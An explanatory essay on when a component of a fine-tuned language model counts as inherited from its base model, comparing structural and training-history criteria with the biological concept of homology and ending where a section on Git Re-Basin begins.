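# Structural and process homology: when is a component of a fine-tuned model inherited from its base model?

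## Neural network components and the biological idea of homology

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further, on other data or with another objective. The original network is called the base model, and the result is called a fine-tune. A fine-tune usually contains parts that look a lot like parts of its base model, and a researcher may want to know whether the fine-tune inherited such a part or formed it afresh. Biologists have a similar problem when they compare a bat's wing with a human arm. They call the relation they are looking for homology, roughly the sameness of a part across different animals, and they have argued about what that sameness consists in since the British anatomist Richard Owen defined a "homologue" in 1843.

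### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its weights, and a large language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text) has billions of them. Let $\theta$ stand for the whole list. Before training starts, a program fills the list with random numbers, the random initialisation $\theta_0$. Training then repeats one step a great many times. The program runs the network on some examples, scores the output with a loss function $L$ on which lower is better, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the score, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In the plainest version the rule is

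$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Developers use more elaborate rules in practice, but every step still begins from the weights that the step before it produced. They also save copies of the weights along the way, and each saved copy is a checkpoint.

Fine-tuning is the same activity with a different start:

$$\theta_{ft} = A(\theta_{base}).$$

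Here $A$ is the entire procedure, which consists of the new data and their order, the objective, the update rule, and the number of steps. It starts from $\theta_{base}$ rather than a new random initialisation. If a developer applies two procedures $A_1$ and $A_2$ to one base model, the two fine-tunes share a history up to $\theta_{base}$ and have separate histories after it. A third network with the same layout and training data, but its own random initialisation, does not share that history, however similar it turns out.

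### Kinds of component

A component is anything in a network that a researcher can pick out and compare with something in another network. The smallest is the neuron, or hidden unit. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function. The resulting number is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds later ones. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also have attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head computes how strongly to draw on each available position and carries information over from them.

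Neurons, heads and layers all have an address, such as "layer 12, head 7". A feature has none. It is a direction in a model's activations that stands for something identifiable in the input, say that the text is in French, and it can run across many neurons at once. Researchers often search for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations $h$ of some layer as

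$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

The $d_i$ are a long list of directions, $b$ is a constant, and training keeps nearly all the amounts $f_i$ at zero for any one input. Each $d_i$ is a candidate feature. A second autoencoder on the same layer can yield a somewhat different list, so the features found depend partly on the autoencoder used.

A circuit is a small set of connected components that produces a given behaviour. One much-studied circuit continues repeated phrases. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous word to each word's representation. A head in a later layer uses that information to find where the current word last occurred and copy the word that followed it.

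The claim that a component causally contributes to a behaviour needs experimental evidence. In ablation, a researcher replaces a component's output with zero or with its average value and checks which behaviours get worse. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

### Swapping two hidden units

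A neuron's address means less than one might think. Take a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, and a single output:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\sigma(w_1 \cdot x + b_1) + a_2\,\sigma(w_2 \cdot x + b_2).$$

Let $\sigma(z)$ be $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, a common choice of activation function. Suppose unit 1 has incoming weights $w_1 = (1, -1)$, bias $b_1 = 0$ and outgoing weight $a_1 = 2$, and unit 2 has $w_2 = (1, 1)$, $b_2 = -1$ and $a_2 = -1$. For the input $x = (3, 1)$, unit 1 has activation $3 - 1 = 2$ and contributes $2 \times 2 = 4$ to the output. Unit 2 has activation $3 + 1 - 1 = 3$ and contributes $-1 \times 3 = -3$. The output is $4 - 3 = 1$.

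If we now swap the two units, along with everything that belongs to them, the output is $-3 + 4$, which is still 1. The output stays the same for every input because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But the outgoing weights have to move with the units. If they stay in place, the output becomes $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 2 = 4$, and the network computes a different function.

This is permutation symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states that, for a hidden layer of any width, every reordering of the units, with their weights and biases, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, so a plain network with several hidden layers has at least $\prod_l n_l!$ equivalent settings of the weights. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces this result to Robert Hecht-Nielsen's work of 1990.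 A network with two hidden layers of ten units each has at least 13 trillion equivalent settings.

Comparing two models is difficult because equivalent networks can look unrelated. In the example, the squared differences between the original network's weights and biases and those in the same positions in the swapped network add up to 28. Setting every weight and bias in the original to zero would be a smaller change by that measure (10), but it would destroy the function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes the space of possible weights as divided into classes, each containing many settings of the weights that produce the same function.

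With the $\sigma$ used above, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10 without changing the output. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) lists some designs that break permutation symmetry, among them sparse networks in which each hidden unit may receive only its own distinct set of inputs. Two such units can't be swapped because their input connections differ.

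In an ordinary dense layer, the random initialisation determines which unit learns which function. Units with the same index in two separately initialised networks therefore do not generally correspond, and a researcher needs a matching algorithm to pair them up. Fine-tuning updates the weights in place, so a fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's numbering.

### The same organ

In the glossary of his published lectures on invertebrate anatomy, Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and ...". He contrasted this with an analogue, a part in one animal that has the same function as a different part in another. An octopus uses its arms to move and grasp, as vertebrates use their limbs, so Owen called the arms analogous to those limbs but denied that they were truly homologous. He considered the scorpion's grasping claws to be homologues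 of antennae, although they differ from antennae in both shape and use.

Owen used an archetype, rather than form or function, to explain what makes two organs the same. Suzuki and Saigo, in *A Category-theoretic Interpretation of the Homology Concept in Biology*, summarise the archetype as a predetermined pattern of which the bodies of actual animals are modifications. On this view, two organs are the same when they correspond to the same element of the pattern.

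Darwin's theory offered a different basis for sameness. In 1870 the zoologist E. Ray Lankester, in *On the use of the term Homology in modern Zoology*, complained that evolutionists were still using Owen's word without saying what they now meant by it. He pointed out that anatomists construct archetypes in their own minds after studying the animals. He proposed to define sameness by descent instead, and called organs in two animals homogenous if both animals inherited them from a single organ in a common ancestor. He called all other close resemblance homoplasy, and attributed most of it to similar forces acting on similar material.

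His best example is the four-chambered heart of birds and mammals. Anatomists of his day regarded each chamber in one group as homologous to its counterpart in the other. But Lankester reasoned that the common ancestor of birds and mammals probably had a three-chambered heart with an undivided ventricle. If so, both groups inherited the ventricle as a whole, but its division into left and right evolved separately in each. The right ventricles of birds and mammals would then be alike without having descended from an ancestral right ventricle. Whether two organs count as homologous therefore depends on how finely one describes them, because they can share by inheritance only the details that their common ancestor already had.

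He also gave an example from outside biology. Two peoples who have never been in contact may each invent a stone axe of similar shape, and this resemblance is homoplasy. If one people then improves its axe and the pattern spreads and varies among its branches, those later axes are related by descent from one original, but their resemblance to the other people's axes is still only homoplasy.

Biologists kept Owen's word "homology" but adopted Lankester's idea of basing the concept on common ancestry. Ancestry entered the definition soon afterwards and is now standard, according to the philosopher Ingo Brigandt in *Homology and the Origin of Correspondence* (2001). Biologists still use "homoplasy" for likeness without a common origin.

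### Likeness as evidence

Anatomists identify homologues by a part's position and connections to neighbouring parts, its fine structure, and its development in the embryo. Brigandt writes that, on the standard view, these criteria are evidence of homology, not part of its definition. The pheneticists, who wanted to classify organisms without assumptions about evolution, tried to do without this distinction by defining homology as a certain kind of similarity. They then had to explain why some similarities counted and others didn't, and their groupings could change when they added more traits.

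The other reason to separate the evidence for homology (similarity) from its definition (common descent) is that either can occur without the other. The two right ventricles are alike but did not descend from one right ventricle. Conversely, bones that form the jaw joint in reptiles became small bones of the mammalian ear, so parts with a common origin can differ greatly in shape and use. In *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates*, Puelles and Garcia-Calero (2026) hold that a hypothesis of homology doesn't require similarity of form or function, and that such similarity can be misleading.

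Lankester got the ear bones wrong. He thought it improbable that the common ancestor of mammals and reptiles had separate bones corresponding to them, and would allow only that the general region was the same. The case is now a textbook homology. His mistake doesn't undermine his definition if the definition concerns what happened and the anatomy is only evidence for it. The philosopher James DiFrisco and the biologist Johannes Jaeger make the general point in *Homology of process* (2021) that judgements of homology are always hypotheses, open to revision when new evidence comes in.

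Brigandt argues that defining homology by common ancestry is circular. A typical definition holds that two features are homologous when they derive from the same, or a corresponding, feature of a common ancestor, but "corresponding" is the notion the definition was meant to explain. To know that a bone in the offspring derives from a certain bone in the parent, we must already know which parental bone it corresponds to. Bones also don't pass directly from parent to offspring. Each generation builds its limbs anew from a fertilised egg, so a change to a parent's limb doesn't cause the same change in the offspring.

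Brigandt imagines a lineage in which mutations would have given the next generation a completely new structure, but reverse mutations restore the old one before reproduction. The old structure appears in every generation, yet he wouldn't expect biologists to call this homology, because the ancestor's structure no longer explains the descendant's. An unbroken series of similar parts is therefore not enough for homology; the parts must also be causally connected. Brigandt thinks genes and proteins meet this requirement more clearly than limbs do, because specific causal processes at the molecular level account for their correspondence. A file of weights, which a computer copies number by number, is closer to a gene than to a limb in this respect.

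### Homology of process

Processes in an embryo, such as laying down the segments of its spine, have an evolutionary history, like body parts. Gilbert and Bolker (2001), in *Homologies Of Process And Modular Elements Of Embryonic Construction*, argued that processes can be homologous just as structures can. Their examples are signalling pathways, chains of proteins through which cells relay the signals that coordinate an embryo's growth. Like a vertebrate limb, such a pathway consists of homologous parts in a homologous arrangement, persists over evolutionary time, and undergoes descent with modification. They defined homology of process as the relation between pathways "that are composed of homologous proteins".

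DiFrisco and Jaeger object that Gilbert and Bolker's definition makes the sameness of a process depend on the sameness of its parts. Evolution often replaces the parts while the process continues, which biologists call developmental system drift. A process that had drifted in this way would no longer count as the same under that definition.

Their main example is somitogenesis, the process by which a vertebrate embryo forms somites, the blocks of tissue that later give rise to vertebrae, ribs and muscles. It involves three interacting activities. Cells in the growing tail end of the embryo contain a genetic oscillator, the segmentation clock. Neighbouring cells exchange signals that keep their clocks running or synchronized. A slower, long-range influence gradually stops the clocks as cells leave the growing zone towards the head, which fixes the boundaries of one somite after another. All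 three activities occur in fishes, birds and mammals.

The clock's molecular components differ a good deal between species. Every known clock relies on genes from the Hes/Her family, but different lineages use different members of it. Cells always signal to each other through the Notch-Delta pathway, but its role varies. In zebrafish it coordinates clocks that can run without it, while in mice and chicks it is needed to start and maintain the oscillation. The sets of genes that oscillate overlap surprisingly little between species, and the clock's period varies widely. A biologist who compared only the components would find a partial resemblance and could miss that the animals share the same process.

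The opposite has happened in sea urchins. Echinoderms, the group that includes sea urchins and starfish, build their adult skeletons with a conserved network of genes. In the sea urchin lineage, the embryo also came to use this network to build a skeleton for the larva. The genes, the network and the skeleton-building activity are homologous to those of the adult, but the larval skeleton is a new structure with no equivalent outside the lineage. DiFrisco and Jaeger admit that one could instead treat the larval skeleton as a repetition of the adult one within the same organism, as vertebrae are repetitions of one another.

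They compare these two cases with two others, segmentation in insects generally and in a group of flies called the Cyclorrhapha, and ask which levels are conserved in each.

| Level | Vertebrate somitogenesis | Insect segmentation | Segmentation in cyclorrhaphan flies | Sea urchin larval skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Developmental process | yes | yes or no, depending on how wide a group one compares | yes | yes |
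| Gene network | partial | partial | yes | yes |
| Individual genes | partial | partial | partial | yes |
| DNA sequence | unknown | no | no | unknown |

No row has "yes" in every column, and DiFrisco and Jaeger can think of no good example of a complex process that stays the same at every level over a large evolutionary distance. According to *Modularity, homology, heterochrony*, the embryologist Gavin de Beer had already argued that homologous structures need not depend on the same genes or develop from the same embryonic tissue layer, although the article adds that both have held up as criteria for homology.

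How, then, can one tell that two processes are homologous? DiFrisco and Jaeger propose six criteria.

1. **Parts.** The same genes, proteins, cells or tissues take part. This is a sensible default for lineages that separated recently, and it weakens with distance. It also carries more weight for a simple activity, such as one protein binding to DNA, than for a complex process with many replaceable parts.
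2. **Outcome.** The processes produce the same structure. The sea urchin larva shows how this can fail.
3. **Topological position.** The processes occupy the same place and time relative to others in the life cycle. Evolution can shift them. Some insects fix most of their segments before gastrulation, the stage at which an embryo folds into layers, and others do so mostly afterwards.
4. **Dynamical properties.** The processes change over time in the same way, as judged from a mathematical model of each.
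5. **Dynamical complexity.** This one adjusts the weight of the fourth. The more variables, kinds of behaviour and separable sub-processes two processes have in common, the less likely it is that they became alike independently.
6. **Transitional forms.** A series of plausible intermediates connects the two processes, even if the ends of the series look quite different.

The fourth criterion compares the dynamics of two processes. A model of a developmental process is a set of equations for quantities such as protein concentrations. Each possible state of the system can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each quantity, and development traces a path through that space. Many paths converge on the same attractor, which may be a resting state or a repeating cycle. The equations also contain parameters, such as the rate at which a protein decays. Changing a parameter can create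 or remove an attractor, and this event is called a bifurcation. In DiFrisco and Jaeger's sense, two processes have the same dynamics when their models have the same arrangement of attractors and bifurcations, even if the molecules involved differ.

A wiring diagram of the genes won't settle the matter, because structure constrains the dynamics of a process without determining them (Jaeger and Monk, 2021, *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology*). In the fruit fly, for example, a single network of gap genes behaves like a set of switches towards the front of the embryo and like a fading oscillator towards the back.

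That network also illustrates the sixth criterion. Some insects add their segments one at a time from a growing tail end, while others, including the fruit fly, mark out nearly all of them at once. In the model, the fly's fading oscillation lies close to the sustained oscillation typical of one-at-a-time segmentation, and a few small changes can turn one method into the other. Fossils hardly ever preserve a developmental process, so the model supplies intermediates that nobody has observed. DiFrisco and Jaeger insist that such possible transitions have to fit into a reconstruction of the actual history, since the model allows a transition in either direction and evolution went in only one.

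They treat all six criteria as evidence of derivation from a common ancestor, but none as necessary or sufficient. They give no formula for weighing conflicting criteria and doubt that there could be one, since such a formula would indirectly reintroduce necessary and sufficient conditions.

One of DiFrisco and Jaeger's own cases depends heavily on that judgement. Insects that add segments one at a time use a clock in each cell, signals that keep neighbouring clocks in step, and a slowing of the clocks towards the head. Vertebrates use the same sub-processes, so the match ought to score well on both dynamical properties and dynamical complexity. DiFrisco and Jaeger nevertheless call the two processes strikingly similar but not homologous. They suggest that such similarity might arise more than once because there are only two workable ways to divide a body axis into segments, one after another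 or all together. But they also note that biologists still disagree about whether the common ancestor of insects and vertebrates had segments.

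## Two criteria for calling a component inherited

An attention head in a fine-tuned model may resemble a head in the base model, and its weights may also derive from that head's weights through training. Either fact could be a reason to call it inherited. Structural homology is correspondence judged by similarity in weights, activations, position or connections, while process homology is correspondence judged by shared training history.

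Both terms come from biology, and machine-learning researchers don't seem to apply either of them to components. Process homology also has a different meaning in biology, where DiFrisco and Jaeger use it for two developmental processes that derive from one ancestral process. The closest usage in machine learning is in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025), which calls two whole models homologous when their weights evolved from the same weights, and uses "homogeneity" for models that merely produce similar outputs. Under this definition, two models are homologous if they started from the same random initialisation, but not if they started from different ones, however much training data they share.

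### The structural argument

The case for judging by likeness runs as follows.

1. Fine-tuning moves weights only a little, so an inherited component stays close to its original.
2. Components without a common origin are not that close to each other.
3. Therefore a component that is close to one in the base model was inherited from it.

Closeness needs a measure. Researchers often write the weights of the two components as lists of numbers, $u$ for the base and $v$ for the fine-tune, and calculate

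$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon(u,v)=\frac{\|u-v\|}{\|u\|}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The other quantity, $\epsilon$, is the size of the change relative to the original weights.

Premise 1 holds up well for ordinary post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight base models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with the assistants their developers made from them. The average cosine within a block (one attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it) was at least 0.99 throughout, and the average $\epsilon$ for a model ranged from 0.006 to 0.156. The changes were small but widespread, and in Llama-3.1-8B all 291 arrays of weights changed.

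Longer training moves the weights much further. The coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 started from the general Qwen2.5 base models and were then trained extensively on specialised text. Wang measured cosines between 0.53 and 0.75 for these models and their bases. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found 0.20 to 0.60 for three such models. Wang's average includes the normalisation weights, while Altaf measured only the attention and feed-forward matrices, which may explain part of the gap. If inheritance required a cosine of 0.99, these models would have inherited nothing. Wang's abstract describes the Qwen coding model as independently trained, although the body of the paper cites the developer's report that it started from the base.

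This objection leaves the inference from closeness to inheritance intact, because that inference needs only premise 2. Premise 1 supports the opposite inference, from distance to no inheritance, and long training breaks only that one. A cosine of 0.5 is also very high for long lists of numbers. Two lists of $n$ independent random numbers centred on zero typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, which is 0.001 for a million weights. Altaf came across two OLMo 2 models that did not share an initialisation, and their cosine was 0.00 over 112 matrices. A fixed threshold is therefore the wrong test, and it is better to ask whether a component is closer to its supposed original than unrelated components ever are.

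Published figures usually average over thousands of components, so they can hide a change in any one of them. One block of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 8,960 hidden units in its feed-forward layer. If fine-tuning replaced 89 of them with unrelated units of the same size and left the others alone, the cosine for the whole layer would still be 0.99. Fine-tuning can be uneven in this way. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter model after 2 and after 32 passes through the same mathematics data, and reports that the longer training moved a small subset of the weights far from the base. An average over outputs can also hide a difference. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) took a model that a developer had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning (training on a reward for correct answers). They replaced about 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of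 words) in its answers with the base model's choices. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from about 25% to about 8%, the level of the base.

A component can also stop working after a small change. When Altaf added random numbers to a model's weights, scaled to the same total size as the change from post-training, the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems dropped from 60% to 5%.

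Premise 2 is more important to the argument and harder to assess. Unrelated models can converge on similar components, as when separately initialised language models each form a head that attends to the previous word. Convergence hardly affects a comparison of weights at the same address, since the numbering of units in two unrelated models is arbitrary. It can mislead a researcher who compares activations or searches the other model for the best match, because such a search tends to find the most similar pair whether or not the two are related. But researchers need these looser comparisons to recognise a component that somebody has moved, so a structural test that can recognise components under more kinds of disguise is also more likely to mistake convergence for inheritance.

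*FNF* (2026), a paper on tracing the origin of language models from their activity, suggests that it can help to compare units by both position and activity. It compares LLaMA2-7B-Chat with its own fine-tunes and with two models that have the same architecture but different training data. In the fine-tunes, the groups of units that overlapped most in position were also the most similar in activity. This was not true of Amber, one of the two separately trained models.

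### The historical argument

The rival argument is based on the meaning of "inherited". Calling a component inherited is a claim about what caused it, and a component can resemble one in the base model for reasons other than inheritance. Therefore only the component's training history can establish that the fine-tuned model inherited it.

Naomi Saphra defended a related view in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. Her title refers to methods that examine only the finished model and ignore how it developed. A structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that the network never used, and a researcher who looks only at the end state can easily invent a purpose for it. In her own example, she and her co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and the results fell into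 clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training runs got trapped in a cluster, but one cluster might have been made up of slower runs on their way to the other. Saved checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some models did cross over to the better cluster.

Saphra conceded that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a neuron is active when a certain property is present. She also conceded that causal claims require interventions as well as observation. She mainly wanted to explain what parts of a model do. The case for using history is stronger for claims of inheritance, because they are about the past.

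The word "only" in the conclusion is too strong. History makes a claim of inheritance true, but likeness can be good evidence of that history, as it is for biologists who define homology by ancestry. A recorded history can also be wrong. Altaf found that two OLMo 2 models were unrelated, although they were the published base model and the published model from the first stage of its post-training, and one would naturally assume that the first was the parent of the second. The post-trained model's weights instead matched the final checkpoint of a mid-training run, with a cosine of 0.995. Altaf could not confirm the reason with the developers. The mismatch would have been easy to miss using stable rank, a structural measure of how far a change is concentrated in a few directions. Stable rank was 0.077 for the difference between the unrelated pair, 0.080 for the real fine-tuning step, and 0.336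 for random noise.

A more serious objection is that the historical criterion is too generous. Under the plain training rule, the weights $w$ of one head after $T$ steps of fine-tuning are

$$w_T = w_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_w L(\theta_t),$$

where $w_0$ is the head's weights in the base model. The term $w_0$ is present for every head, neuron and layer, except for any that the developer adds. If a base weight of 0.8 receives changes that add up to −0.8, it ends at zero, and it still descends from the base weight. The criterion therefore calls every component of an ordinary fine-tune inherited. It can't separate a component that fine-tuning preserved from one that it repurposed (gave a new job that builds on the old one) or overwrote (left with no trace of its old job).

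It also needs to identify which part of the ancestor a given part corresponds to, a question Brigandt raised about bones. We can match neurons and heads by their addresses, but a feature has no address or weights of its own. Many weights produce it together, and all of them have a history in the base. Whether the feature itself does depends on whether the base had a corresponding direction, and we can find that out only by comparing activations or the features' effects.

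### If the base had lacked the component

One way to repair the historical criterion is to ask what would have happened otherwise. Let $P$ be a property of a component, such as the copying that continues repeated phrases. Take a base model $B$ that has $P$ and an altered version $B^-$ that lacks it. Run the same fine-tuning procedure $A$ on both, several times with the data in different orders, and calculate

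$$\Delta = \Pr[P \text{ in } A(B)] - \Pr[P \text{ in } A(B^-)].$$

If the fine-tune has $P$, a $\Delta$ close to 1 means it has $P$ because the base had it, while a $\Delta$ close to 0 means fine-tuning would have produced $P$ anyway. The same test can identify repurposing. Suppose a head has lost $P$ and acquired a different property $Q$. If $Q$ appears only when the base had $P$, fine-tuning has repurposed the old component. If $Q$ appears equally often when the base lacked $P$, fine-tuning has overwritten it.

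The test must state a property, and whether a component counts as inherited can depend on how that property is described, as it did for Lankester's hearts. For example, a fine-tuned model might inherit a general ability to copy from its base model but learn during fine-tuning to copy only the names of chemicals.

A researcher could make $B^-$ by setting the component's weights to zero, replacing them with random numbers, or training a new base on data that never teaches $P$. These methods may give different answers. Zeroing a head also removes everything else it did, so $P$ might fail to appear because fine-tuning went toward repairing that damage. Or $P$ might reappear in a different head, in which case the original weights were needed for $P$ to appear in the same head, but not for the model to have $P$.

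Even with a perfect $B^-$, the counterfactual test can miss inheritance. Suppose a base has a copying head that survives fine-tuning untouched, but the fine-tuning run is so long that a base without the head would have developed one. $\Delta$ is then 0, although the head in the fine-tuned model is plainly the one from the base. Philosophers call this preemption. When two people throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, that stone is the cause, even if the second would have broken the bottle anyway. The counterfactual test measures whether the fine-tune depended on the base for a property, but identifying the weights the property came from requires the history of the actual run.

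### Descent, continuity and parallel development

The phrase "shared training trajectory" can refer to any of three relations, and they support different conclusions.

Common descent relates components in two models whose weights go back to the same initialisation or checkpoint, usually two fine-tunes of one base. Continuity relates a component at one moment of training to the same component later in the same run, so it also connects a base model's head to the corresponding head in a fine-tune. Parallel development relates components that formed at a similar time or in a similar way in independently initialised models. Because no weights passed between these models, neither inherited anything from the other or from a common source, even if their training curves agree closely.

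To show that two models inherited a component, we have to identify a common ancestor that already had it. For example, two models that start from the same random weights and then train on different data have homologous weights by Zhang and Goldstein's definition, but their common ancestor contained only noise. If both models later form a copying head at the same address, the heads' weights have a common origin, but each model learned to copy separately.

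### A shuffled copy, a twin and a head with a new job

Reordering the hidden units of a copied model does not change its origin. Wang shuffled all the hidden units of the feed-forward layer in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The block's output stayed the same apart from rounding error, as permutation symmetry requires, but the cosine between the base's feed-forward weights and those of the corresponding assistant fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. A structural test that compares weights position by position would therefore wrongly classify every unit in the layer as unrelated. Shuffling attention heads had a similar effect, with cosines of 0.07 to 0.15 in three models.

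Wang also tried rescaling, which multiplies some weights and divides others so that the effects cancel. The cosine stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, but the measure of relative change grew by a factor of 7 to 23. So a structural criterion has to specify both a measure and the transformations it should ignore. The historical criterion classifies the shuffled copy correctly, provided the shuffle was recorded. Without that record, nobody could tell from the numbering which unit came from which.

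A twin is a model with the same architecture and training data as the original but a different random seed. The crude structural test compares weights at matching addresses, where the two models look unrelated, so it gives the right answer. A better test first pairs up similar units, which is necessary to recognize the shuffled copy, but with the twin it may find strong likeness and wrongly report inheritance. The historical criterion rules out inheritance because the two models share no ancestor.

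A head can also change function while remaining the same head. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied two kinds of head in 12 language models. Induction heads continue repeated phrases by copying. Function-vector heads encode which task a series of examples in the prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. They scored heads on both abilities at successive training checkpoints. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. They never saw the reverse. The historical criterion counts each of these as one head throughout, even though comparing its attention patterns early and late in training would suggest two different components.

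These heads changed during pretraining, while their own weights were changing. A developer could instead freeze a head's weights and train only the layers before it. The head would then receive different inputs and might do something new with them. The cosine similarity between its weights and the originals would be exactly 1, but its activations might have little in common with the old ones. In that case the head would be preserved by a test of weights but not by a test of activations, so "structural likeness" doesn't name a single test. Owen's definition of a homologue allowed for any variety of function, so under it the frozen head is still the same organ.

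Fine-tuning can also strengthen a component's existing function. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a circuit that identifies the recipient in a sentence, such as "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". After fine-tuning on that task, removing the circuit's original heads changed performance much more than it had in the original model. Copying the heads' attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original showed that each head had become better at its original function. The component meets both the historical and the functional criteria, so "inherited" is a natural description, although fine-tuning has changed it somewhat.

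### Five axes of correspondence

The most explicit list of ways in which components of two models can correspond comes from a different project. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks when a finding about one language model should carry over to another, such as what it would mean to say that a second model has the same circuit as the first. Trott proposes five axes of correspondence, inspired by how neuroscientists classify cells across animals.

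| Axis | Two components correspond when they | Place under the two criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | meet the same functional definition | neither by itself: this is analogy in Owen's sense |
| Developmental | form at a similar point in training | neither by itself: this is parallel development unless the models also share an ancestor |
| Positional | sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | structural |
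| Relational | interact with other components in a similar way | structural |
| Configurational | occupy a corresponding region of weight space or activation space | structural |

The developmental axis is the one most likely to mislead a reader looking for process homology. Trott tested it on models trained from separate seeds, in which heads that attend to the previous word formed at about the same time but in varying positions. Those heads have no common ancestor, so their similar timing suggests that the task and the architecture constrain how training unfolds. DiFrisco and Jaeger offer the same kind of explanation for the similarity between insect and vertebrate segmentation.

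The five axes don't include common descent. This is reasonable given Trott's question, since a researcher who wants to know whether a circuit will appear in another model doesn't need to know whether it was inherited. Trott thinks functional alignment is probably the only axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits perform the same function. Inheritance doesn't require functional alignment, because an inherited head can change function.

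Descent does enter Trott's account in how it identifies a model, which is by architecture, initial parameters and training data. A fine-tune's initial parameters are the trained weights of its base. This affects how much evidence a set of models provides. If ten models trained from separate seeds all contain a certain head, we have observed training produce it ten times, but if ten fine-tunes of one base all kept the head from that base, training may have produced it only once.

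## Similar structure: matching weights and activations

The simplest structural test compares each unit of the fine-tune with the base unit that has the same number. One can calculate the cosine of their two lists of weights, or the L2 distance between them, which is the ordinary straight-line distance $\|u-v\|$. An identity links the two measures:

$$\|u-v\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\cos(u,v).$$

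Distance and cosine similarity differ mainly in how they treat the size of the weights. If training makes all of a unit's weights 10% larger, the distance between the old and new weights grows, but their cosine similarity stays at 1.

Same-index comparison suits a base and its fine-tune because the fine-tune normally keeps the base's numbering in both weights and activations. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, compared models at the residual stream, the list of numbers that every transformer layer adds its output to. Among Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with a common base, 96.2% to 100% of the entries in that list kept the same position.

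Two models with separate initialisations have no such common numbering, for a reason that Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, state exactly. Suppose a developer reorders the hidden units of a random initialisation $\theta_0$ and then trains as before. Ordinary training rules treat all units alike, so the result is the same trained network in the new order:

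$$A(\pi(\theta_0)) = \pi(A(\theta_0)),$$

where $\pi$ is the reordering. Every order of the units was equally likely before training, so every order is equally likely afterwards. A rule that gave each unit a different step size according to its number would break the equality, but such rules are unusual. Trott notes that a head's index within its layer is just as arbitrary.

A fine-tune can also lose the unit numbering it shares with its base model if someone reorders its units after training, as Wang's shuffled layer showed. A researcher then has to work out which unit in the fine-tune corresponds to which unit in the base model.

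### Pairing the units

Matching means pairing the units of two models so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. The first step is to calculate the cosine between every unit of the base and every unit of the fine-tune. For a layer of three units, the result might be this:

| | Fine-tune unit 1 | Fine-tune unit 2 | Fine-tune unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base unit 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
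| Base unit 2 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Base unit 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The second step is to choose one entry from each row and each column so that the chosen entries have the largest sum. Mathematicians call this the linear assignment problem. In symbols, one looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i C_{i,\pi(i)},$$

where $C$ is the table and $\pi(i)$ is the partner of base unit $i$. Three units allow six pairings. Leaving every unit with its own number gives $0.1+0.3+0.8=1.2$. Pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 1, and 3 with 3 gives $0.9+0.95+0.8=2.65$, and no other pairing exceeds 1.25. The last step is to read off the permutation: the fine-tune's first two units have changed places.

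The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. Trying every pairing would take far too long in a layer with thousands of units. Repeatedly taking the largest entry and removing its row and column can miss the best pairing. With the rows (0.9, 0.8) and (0.85, 0.1), that method takes 0.9 and then 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the other pairing totals 1.65.

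We also have to decide which weights describe a unit. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins a unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one list and matches units on that list. This is easy in a network with one hidden layer, because the inputs and outputs have a fixed order. In a deeper network, the order of a unit's weights depends on the order of the units in the layers before and after it. We therefore have to match those layers before we can compare units in this one, but matching them requires matching their own neighbouring layers first.

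### Git Re-Basin

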